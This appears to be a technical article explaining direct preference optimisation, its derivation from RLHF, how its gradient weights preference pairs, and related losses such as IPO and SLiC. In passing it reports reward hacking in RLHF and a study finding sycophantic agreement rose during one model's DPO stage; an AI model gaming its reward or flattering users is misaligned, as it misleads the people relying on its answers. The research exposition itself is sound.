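# Direct preference optimisation and the weighting of preference pairs by difficulty or confidence

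## Training a language model on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way of fitting a model to people's preferences. Their loss applies the same formula to every pair. Many later methods instead weight pairs by how hard they are for the model or how far their labels can be trusted, and these methods often differ in which pairs they weight more heavily.

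A language model gives every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Preference training usually comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has then imitated good answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Comparisons are still useful at that point because people can often pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an excellent one.

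### Where the pairs come from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes the sample prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose a model produces two answers. One offers five concrete suggestions, such as asking for a different kind of project. The other offers three and then repeats the first in new words. A reader would pick the answer with five suggestions, and the preference pair would consist of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It would not record how much better the chosen answer was or how long the reader hesitated.

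Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them rank a model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts, some from users of OpenAI's interface and some from the contractors themselves. Ouyang and colleagues state that the data mostly reflected the preferences of the contractors and the researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense.

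Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers also use a strong language model as the judge. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took this approach to build a dataset that is used throughout work on DPO. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models answer each one. They chose the four at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 down to models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt together and had to give a reason for each score, which Cui and colleagues hoped would keep its scoring consistent. This produced 340,025 pairs, nearly three times as many as in the largest human-labelled dataset they list.

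These labels only partly agree with human judgements. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model (a network that scores answers) on UltraFeedback's scores alone and tested it on four sets of human comparisons. It picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A version also trained on human-labelled data reached 71.0%. Disagreement between people explains part of the shortfall, but some of GPT-4's labels must be wrong. UltraFeedback keeps its scores, so each pair has a score gap (the difference between the scores that the outside judge gives the two answers), which standard DPO doesn't use.

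A reward model can label the pairs. *Ministral 3* (Mistral AI, 2026) describes sampling two answers from the policy and ranking them with a pairwise reward model. An answer that falls into an endless loop loses automatically.

Some developers decide which answer in a pair to prefer by which model wrote it, instead of using a judge. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took each chosen answer from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the stronger model's answers would be better. Further supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers made Olmo 3's reasoning model worse, but preference training that paired them with the much weaker answers improved it. The risk is that the trained model learns any difference between the two models, including unwanted ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement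 Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 during its DPO stage. Training only on strong-against-weak pairs produced a higher rate than training only on pairs that a GPT judge had labelled.

The source of the answers also matters. Offline DPO uses a fixed dataset, while online DPO samples new answers from the current policy at every step and has a judge or reward model label them. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tried both on an 8-billion-parameter model from the same starting point. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, offline DPO left the score almost unchanged (80.0 against 80.2), and online DPO raised it to 86.1. The offline and online data came from different judges, though, so the source of the answers may not explain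 the whole difference.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from a pair one needs a rule that connects the quality of two answers with the chance that a judge prefers one to the other. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that nobody observes directly, and that the probability of $y_1$ beating $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

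Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. So under the model, the better answer sometimes loses, most often when the two rewards are close.

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no probability. The derivation of DPO depends on this property, although it also means that comparisons can never fix the absolute level of a reward.

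The model also assumes that all annotators share a single scale of quality, but their standards differ. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that treating annotators' preferences as uniform biases the trained model towards the majority's preferences.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, the standard way to use comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues began by fine-tuning GPT-3 on their contractors' demonstrations, with about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on the rankings. Under Bradley–Terry, with $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

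$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The loss is small when the reward model puts the chosen answer well ahead. Finally they let the language model write answers to some 31,000 further prompts, scored these with the reward model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to push the language model towards higher scores.

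The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model of 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and they preferred the full-size tuned model to the original in 85% of comparisons. But the procedure is computationally demanding. Besides the policy and the reward model, PPO needs a "critic" network to estimate how well an answer is going, and the policy has to generate fresh text throughout training. Liu and colleagues also list reward hacking as a problem, where the policy finds answers that score highly without being good.

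### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as the reinforcement learning stage and reaches a loss that needs neither a reward model nor sampling. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which the policy starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The constant $\beta$, here called the temperature, sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the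 policy could start producing answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring ones.

This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, put both terms under a single average and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

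where

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

On the right-hand side, $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. The KL term is subtracted, and it is never negative and is zero exactly when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one.

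A lower temperature $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model to gain reward. Suppose there are only two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The best policy then gives the better answer 73% of the time with $\beta=1$, 88% with $\beta=0.5$, and more than 99.99% with $\beta=0.1$.

The formula is of little use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by reading the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

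$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Any reward can thus be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels in the subtraction. Write $\rho_\pi(x,y)=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the log-ratio, which compares a policy's probability for an answer with the reference model's. The result is then

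$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_{\pi_r}(x,y_w)-\rho_{\pi_r}(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

Everything left is something a computer can evaluate by running two models over two answers. The last step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum and to choose $\theta$ so that the labels in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ become as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

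$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

It is the reward model's loss from RLHF with one substitution. Where that loss has $r_\phi$, the output of a separate network, this one has $\hat r_\theta$, the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the trainable policy's log-ratio:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y).$$

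The implicit margin $m$ of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model equals an implicit reward plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. This amount changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so using the implicit reward loses no generality.

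At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of a chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta=0.1$ the margin rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls only to 0.63. Larger margins are still easy to reach, because an answer's probability is a product over what may be hundreds of tokens and small changes in each token's probability compound. The size of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without the exact form of the loss. Xu and colleagues used 0.1 for online DPO and 25 for an offline variant that normalises for answer length.

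A negative margin means that the model's implicit rewards rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. A positive margin means that the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. The policy may still give the rejected answer the higher probability if that answer was far more probable under the reference model.

The loss does not account for the score gap or for doubt about the label. A pair that GPT-4 scored 5 against 1 enters the loss in the same way as a pair it scored 4 against 3.75, although the gradient treats pairs differently as their margins diverge during training.

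Rafailov and colleagues found that, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Their method assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset. Reusing a public dataset such as UltraFeedback usually breaks that assumption, because other models wrote its answers.

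### Win rates and the tests behind them

Most comparisons of DPO variants use a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the most familiar example, AlpacaEval 2. The tested model and the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 prompts. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers to each prompt, shown in random order, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline would score 50% against itself.

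The judge tends to score longer answers higher. When Dubois and colleagues prompted the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%. When they prompted it to give as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the win rates under the same two instructions were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with the model ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. It matters for DPO because a training method that only lengthens answers can otherwise look like a better one.

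Arena-Hard uses more demanding prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena and sorted them by topic. They had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving, and kept 500. A judge model uses a five-point scale to compare each answer with one from an early GPT-4, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a score with a confidence interval. Across 20 leading models of the time, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% for MT-Bench, an older test.

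A win rate compares a model's answers with those of one baseline, as scored by one judge. A score of 40% does not mean that 40% of the answers are good, and a higher score need not mean a more truthful or safer model. Win rates from different judges are not comparable, as Xu and colleagues caution about their own AlpacaEval results, for which they used a Llama model as judge. The usual set-up is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4 labels the UltraFeedback training data and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers on AlpacaEval 2. Part of any gain may therefore be a closer fit to what that family of models rates highly.

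### DPO in current models

Developers' reports from late 2025 and 2026 show DPO in regular use, mostly as one stage among several. Ettinger and colleagues used it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's reasoning model, with 200,000 prompts, 32,778 of them from UltraFeedback. Xu and colleagues applied it to Apertus 1.5 after reinforcement learning, and the average score on their development tests rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The Arabic-centred models in *Jais 2* (2026) rely on DPO for preference alignment, and Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on about 700,000 conversations with length-normalised methods related to DPO. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA tried a small DPO run built from 2,000 reasoning tasks to stop a model from calling tools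 it did not have, and such calls became rarer. Mistral AI made online DPO the last stage for both the instruction-following and the reasoning versions of Ministral 3. It also replaced the hard label in the loss with weights proportional to the reward model's probability that each answer is the better one.

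## The weight DPO already gives each pair

Mistral AI added weights to the DPO loss, but standard DPO already weights pairs through its gradient, which the optimiser uses to change the parameters and reduce the loss. Pairs soon contribute unequally to the gradient during training, which some papers overlook. *Beyond Pairs* (2026), for example, contrasts its method with pairwise objectives that "assign uniform weight to each edge", where an edge is one preference between two answers. That is true of the loss formula, which adds up the pairs with no multiplier on any of them.

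### The gradient of the loss

The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]=-\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{gradient weight}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

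Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The reference model is frozen, so it drops out of the bracket, but it still affects the weight through $m$. The temperature $\beta$ in front scales every pair equally. The size of the bracket can also vary between pairs, so a pair's influence depends on more than its gradient weight.

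Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the labelled outcome, and the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability they assign to the opposite outcome. DPO therefore updates the model in proportion to how wrong its prediction was. Since all margins start at zero, all weights start at 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out. The weights then diverge as training changes the margins.

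Take three pairs that have reached different margins partway through training:

| Implicit margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The pair at −3 has 20 times the weight of the pair at +3. The weight can never exceed 1, so a weight that starts at 0.50 can at most double, however badly the model ranks the pair. But it can fall almost to zero, so DPO's weighting mainly reduces the influence of pairs the model has learned.

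With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 3 means that the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of $e^{30}$, about ten trillion. If each answer has 300 tokens, it is enough for the log-probability of each chosen token to rise by 0.05 on average and that of each rejected token to fall by the same amount.

Because this weight shrinks as the margin grows, the model can match divided opinion. Suppose four annotators compare the same two answers and three prefer the first. Three labels push the margin up with a total weight of $3\sigma(-m)$, and one pushes it down with a weight of $\sigma(m)$. These balance at $m=\log 3\approx1.1$, where the model gives the first answer a 75% chance of winning, the same as the share of annotators who preferred it. If every label had the same constant weight, three would always outweigh one and the margin would grow without limit.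 Most datasets have only one label per pair, so no opposing label pushes the margin down, and only the shrinking weight slows its growth.

Rafailov and colleagues tried training without the weight, raising the log-probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones at constant strength. This method is known as unlikelihood training. When they asked the resulting model to summarise Reddit posts, it mostly repeated the word "when". A constant weight keeps pushing down rejected answers that are already very improbable, which can ruin the model's text overall. The experiment shows that the weight needs to fade, but it doesn't show that $\sigma(-m)$ is the best way to do this.

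### Easy, hard and mislabelled pairs

In the pair of answers about career enthusiasm, one answer repeats itself. The pair is easy, and a model soon learns to rank it correctly. At a margin of +3 its weight is 0.05, so further training on it changes the model little.

A hard but correctly labelled pair might consist of two solutions to a maths problem, where the rejected one reads more fluently but has an arithmetic slip. If the model's margin is −3, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.95. This high weight is useful because the update corrects a real mistake.

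If an annotator of the career pair clicked the wrong button and swapped the labels, the margin would change from +3 to −3 and the weight would rise from 0.05 to 0.95. A nearly inactive pair would become one of the most influential in the dataset, and its update would wrongly favour the repetitive answer.

DPO gives the maths pair and the mislabelled career pair the same weight because the weight depends only on the margin, which is −3 for both. To tell them apart, a method needs more information, such as a judge's scores or a second annotator's label, or an assumption about which kind of pair is more common.

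As the model improves, mislabelled pairs make up a larger share of the pairs with negative margins. Suppose 10% of labels reverse the true preference (the flip rate), and the model ranks 80% of pairs according to the true preference, whether or not the label is right. Then 18% of all pairs have negative margins because the model is wrong and 8% because the label is wrong, so mislabelled pairs make up 31% of the negative ones. If the model ranks 95% of pairs correctly, the figures are 4.5% and 9.5%, and the mislabelled share rises to 68%. Giving more weight to negative margins may therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one trained on the same data.

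### Ways to change the weighting

A method can multiply the loss by a pair weight, change the function applied to the margin, change $\beta$, add a target margin (an amount by which the chosen answer must beat the rejected one), or drop the pair. The table applies one example of each to the three pairs, with $\beta$ starting at 0.1.

| Change | Weight at −3 | Weight at 0 | Weight at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
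| Standard DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pair weight of 0.5 on the first pair | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Loss of $-m$ instead of $-\log\sigma(m)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\beta$ lowered to 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Target margin of 2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| First pair dropped | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A pair weight multiplies DPO's gradient weight by the same factor at every margin. For example, *GFRIEND* (2025) gives each answer a preference level $g$ and weights each pair by $\log(1+e^{\alpha|g^+-g^-|})$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the gap between levels counts. With $\alpha=1$, a pair with a gap of 3 gets a weight of 3.05, while two answers at the same level still get 0.69. Such weights add information that the margin does not contain, but DPO's own weight still applies, so even a pair with a large gap has less effect on the gradient once the model has learned it.

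Unlikelihood training uses the constant weight in the third row, and other functions of the margin weight pairs differently. Lowering $\beta$ shrinks every margin for the same change in probabilities. With $\beta=0.01$, the margins of ±3 become ±0.3, so the weighting is close to uniform. The gradient is also multiplied by $\beta$, so lowering it makes each step smaller unless the learning rate rises. Some methods vary $\beta$ during training, as *β-DPO* (2024) does according to the quality of the data.

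A target margin $\tau$ changes the loss to $-\log\sigma(m-\tau)$ and the weight to $\sigma(\tau-m)$. The target raises the weight of every pair, but proportionally most for pairs the model has learned. With a target of 2, the pair at −3 has less than 4 times the weight of the pair at +3. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) points out that standard DPO can be read as already having a target margin. The implicit margin equals $\beta a_\theta-\beta a_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $a_\theta$ and $a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's, under the policy and the reference model respectively. Here $\beta a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ acts as a target that varies by pair, and it is negative when the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

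Dropping a pair fixes its weight at zero throughout training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removes pairs whose rejected answer scores at least as high as the chosen one, and finds that 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets meet this condition. The scores can also be wrong, so some of the removed pairs may be labelled correctly. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) splits UltraFeedback into three parts by score gap and finds that training on the small-gap part gives the lowest win rates. But it warns against discarding these pairs, citing earlier work in which filtering out difficult pairs hurt DPO. Small-gap pairs may still be useful when combined with others.

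### Fixed and differentiated weights

Some pair weights depend on the model being trained. It then matters whether the gradient step treats the weight as a constant or differentiates it along with the loss. If the weight is $s(m)$ and the DPO loss is $\ell(m)$, the derivative of their product is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[s(m)\,\ell(m)\big]=s(m)\,\ell'(m)+s'(m)\,\ell(m).$$

Treating the weight as a constant leaves only the first term of the gradient. Programmers do this with an operation called "detach" or "stop-gradient", which stops gradients from passing through the weight, although the weight is still recomputed at each step. Differentiating the weight as well adds the second term, which can reverse the update.

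Suppose a method tries to play down doubtful pairs by using the model's own probability for the label, $\sigma(m)$, as the pair weight. The three pairs then get these gradient weights:

| Implicit margin | Weight held fixed | Weight differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With the fixed weight, the pair at −3 has little influence but still pushes the model towards the labelled preference. With the differentiated weight, its gradient weight is negative, so training makes the rejected answer more probable relative to the chosen one. This lowers the weighted loss because the pair weight shrinks faster than the DPO loss grows. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) gives this risk as the reason for detaching the weights in weighted preference optimisation (WPO), which gives more weight to pairs that fit the current policy.

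DPO's own gradient weight behaves like a fixed one. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the loss as two log-likelihood terms, one for each answer, both multiplied by the same detached weight, and the rewritten loss has the same gradient as DPO. Pair weights from outside the model, such as a judge's score gap, don't depend on the parameters, so detaching them does not change the gradient.

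### How often DPO corrects a wrong ranking

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking, even though it gives more weight to pairs with negative margins. They count a pair as correctly ranked when the policy gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This ranking uses only the policy's probabilities, whereas the implicit margin compares them with the reference model's.

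They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human comparisons, using three random seeds per model, and followed 1,000 randomly chosen training pairs. In the Pythia run that they present in detail, the loss fell steadily. But when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that the reference model got wrong. The share of correct rankings rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

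The formula for the implicit margin explains why. Let $c=\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big)$ measure how strongly the reference model favours the rejected answer. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, or equivalently, when its margin is at least $\beta c$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=30$, the margin must reach +3. By then the pair's loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05 and its weight from 0.50 to 0.05, so DPO is barely updating on the pair by the time the policy ranks it correctly.

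Every pair in the experiment started at a weight of 0.50, and the weights of the misranked pairs fell as their margins rose. The exception was a group that the reference model had ranked correctly and the policy came to rank wrongly. These pairs must have had negative margins and therefore weights above 0.50. So the heaviest weights went at least partly to mistakes that arose during training, while many of the reference model's mistakes remained as their weights fell. People sometimes summarise the result as DPO failing to correct the pairs it weights most, but the experiment doesn't quite show that.

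Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) cite the finding in *FocalPO* as a reason to give misranked pairs less weight, while Deng and colleagues respond to it by arguing that such pairs need more.

Chen and colleagues also tested models that other developers had released. On a set of comparisons with four human votes each, two DPO-trained models, Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B, each ranked 42% of pairs correctly. This is partly because chosen answers tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. After correction for length, the figures were 54% and 53%.

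Perfect DPO training would not rank every pair correctly either. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen answer, the best policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=-c+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.75$ and $\beta=0.1$, the last term is about 11. This is less than $c=30$, so the best policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Chen and colleagues nonetheless estimate that ideal training would have ranked about 99% of pairs correctly for Zephyr and Tülu 2 (the median over several values of $\beta$). This estimate is generous because they treat four unanimous votes as 99.9% agreement.

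A wrong raw ranking doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. When Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rates on 500 answers, the two rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. The pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones, which had clearer preferences, so difficulty in their sense partly reflects length and ambiguous labels. The training experiments used one dataset and models of at most 7 billion parameters, but the theorem holds for DPO at any scale.

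### Weights that fade too early

Later work has concentrated on pairs for which the reference model prefers the rejected answer. On these pairs, the weight can shrink while the policy still prefers the rejected answer, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, with $\beta=1$, the chosen answer's log-probability is 3 below the rejected one's under the reference model and 1 below under the policy. Because the gap has narrowed by 2, the weight is already down to 0.12.

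A better reference model only partly solves this. Yuan and colleagues tested three reference models based on Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. Even the best, which had already had preference training, favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs and leaves DPO unchanged on the rest. In the example, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73.

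With identical settings, HyPO raised the share of evaluation pairs with a correct raw ranking from 55.9% to 60.4%, and the judge preferred its answers to DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons. The full method, which also uses a stronger reference model and a fixed target margin, beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points across AlpacaEval 2 scores for two Llama 3 models. Without those additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so the change to the weighting accounts for roughly half of the gain.

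Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, theoretically analyse the same region, where a policy has improved on the reference model but still prefers the rejected answer. They prove that the gradient weakens as the policy approaches the correct ranking, and argue that training can get stuck there. They also conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different goals in this region, which is doubtful because Chen and colleagues' formula gives both methods the same best policy, even on pairs that policy ranks wrongly. Yang and colleagues accept that such a ranking can be the optimal trade-off in RLHF. It is a failure only by a standard other than the original objective, which deliberately keeps the policy close to the reference model.

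Other researchers keep DPO's weight and add a penalty to the loss. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) has the reference model answer each prompt by picking the most likely token at every step. The penalty applies to that answer while the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one.

Keeping the weight on these pairs high assumes their labels are right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the reference model may disagree with a label because the label is wrong, in which case HyPO can amplify the error more than DPO would.

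## Other preference losses and the weights they imply

DPO's gradient weight of $\sigma(-m)$ comes from its logistic loss. If a method replaces that loss with another function $f(m)$ of the implicit margin, the weight becomes $-f'(m)$, its downward slope. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that several early methods differ from DPO in this way, and that their losses were already used to train classifiers. Other methods measure the margin differently or don't use pairs.

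### A squared loss with a finite target

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so when all the labels on a pair agree, no finite margin minimises it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this as a cause of overfitting. The Bradley–Terry model can match a unanimous preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is. Few preferences are unanimous, but a dataset with one label per pair makes them look unanimous. If 80% of people would choose an answer, a single label still records either 100% or 0%. The problem is milder in RLHF because the reward model usually underfits, which keeps the rewards finite.

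Identity preference optimisation (IPO), their alternative, replaces the reward with the probability that an answer beats a random one from the distribution that produced the data. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has an effect. If $h=m/\beta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios without the temperature, the loss on a pair is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\tau=\beta$, multiplying by the constant $\beta^2$ gives $(m-\tfrac12)^2$. Every pair then has a target margin of 1/2 and a gradient weight of $1-2m$. The weight is negative above the target, so training pulls the margin back down.

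When three of four annotators prefer the same answer, DPO settles at a margin of about 1.1 and IPO at 0.25. If all four agree, DPO's margin grows without limit, while IPO's stops at 0.5. If there are only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and everyone prefers the first, IPO's best policy gives the first answer a probability of 62% with $\tau=1$ and 99.3% with $\tau=0.1$. DPO's best policy gives it 100% in both cases.

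Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies over three answers and saw the same pattern. DPO pushed the probability of an answer that always won towards 1 at every $\tau$ they tried, whereas IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\tau$ was large. They didn't test language models, and they note that stopping training early also limits overfitting.

IPO does not protect against labels that contradict the model. Its weight grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so a mislabelled pair at −3 has seven times the weight of a pair at 0, compared with less than twice under DPO.

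Chen and colleagues point out that the target is also relative to the reference model. With $\tau=0.1$, the IPO target is a shift of 5 in the log-probability difference between the answers, towards the preferred one. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 30 higher than the preferred answer's, a policy that meets this target exactly still gives it one that is 25 higher.

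### Hinge losses and SLiC

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, proposed sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback as a simpler substitute for PPO. Their loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x).$$

The first part is a hinge loss that decreases linearly as the chosen answer's log-probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, and is zero once the difference reaches $\delta$ (set to 1 in the paper). The second part raises the probability of a target answer $y^*$, which comes either from the fine-tuning data or from the model's own best-ranked samples. This term keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model without a second copy of the network in memory.

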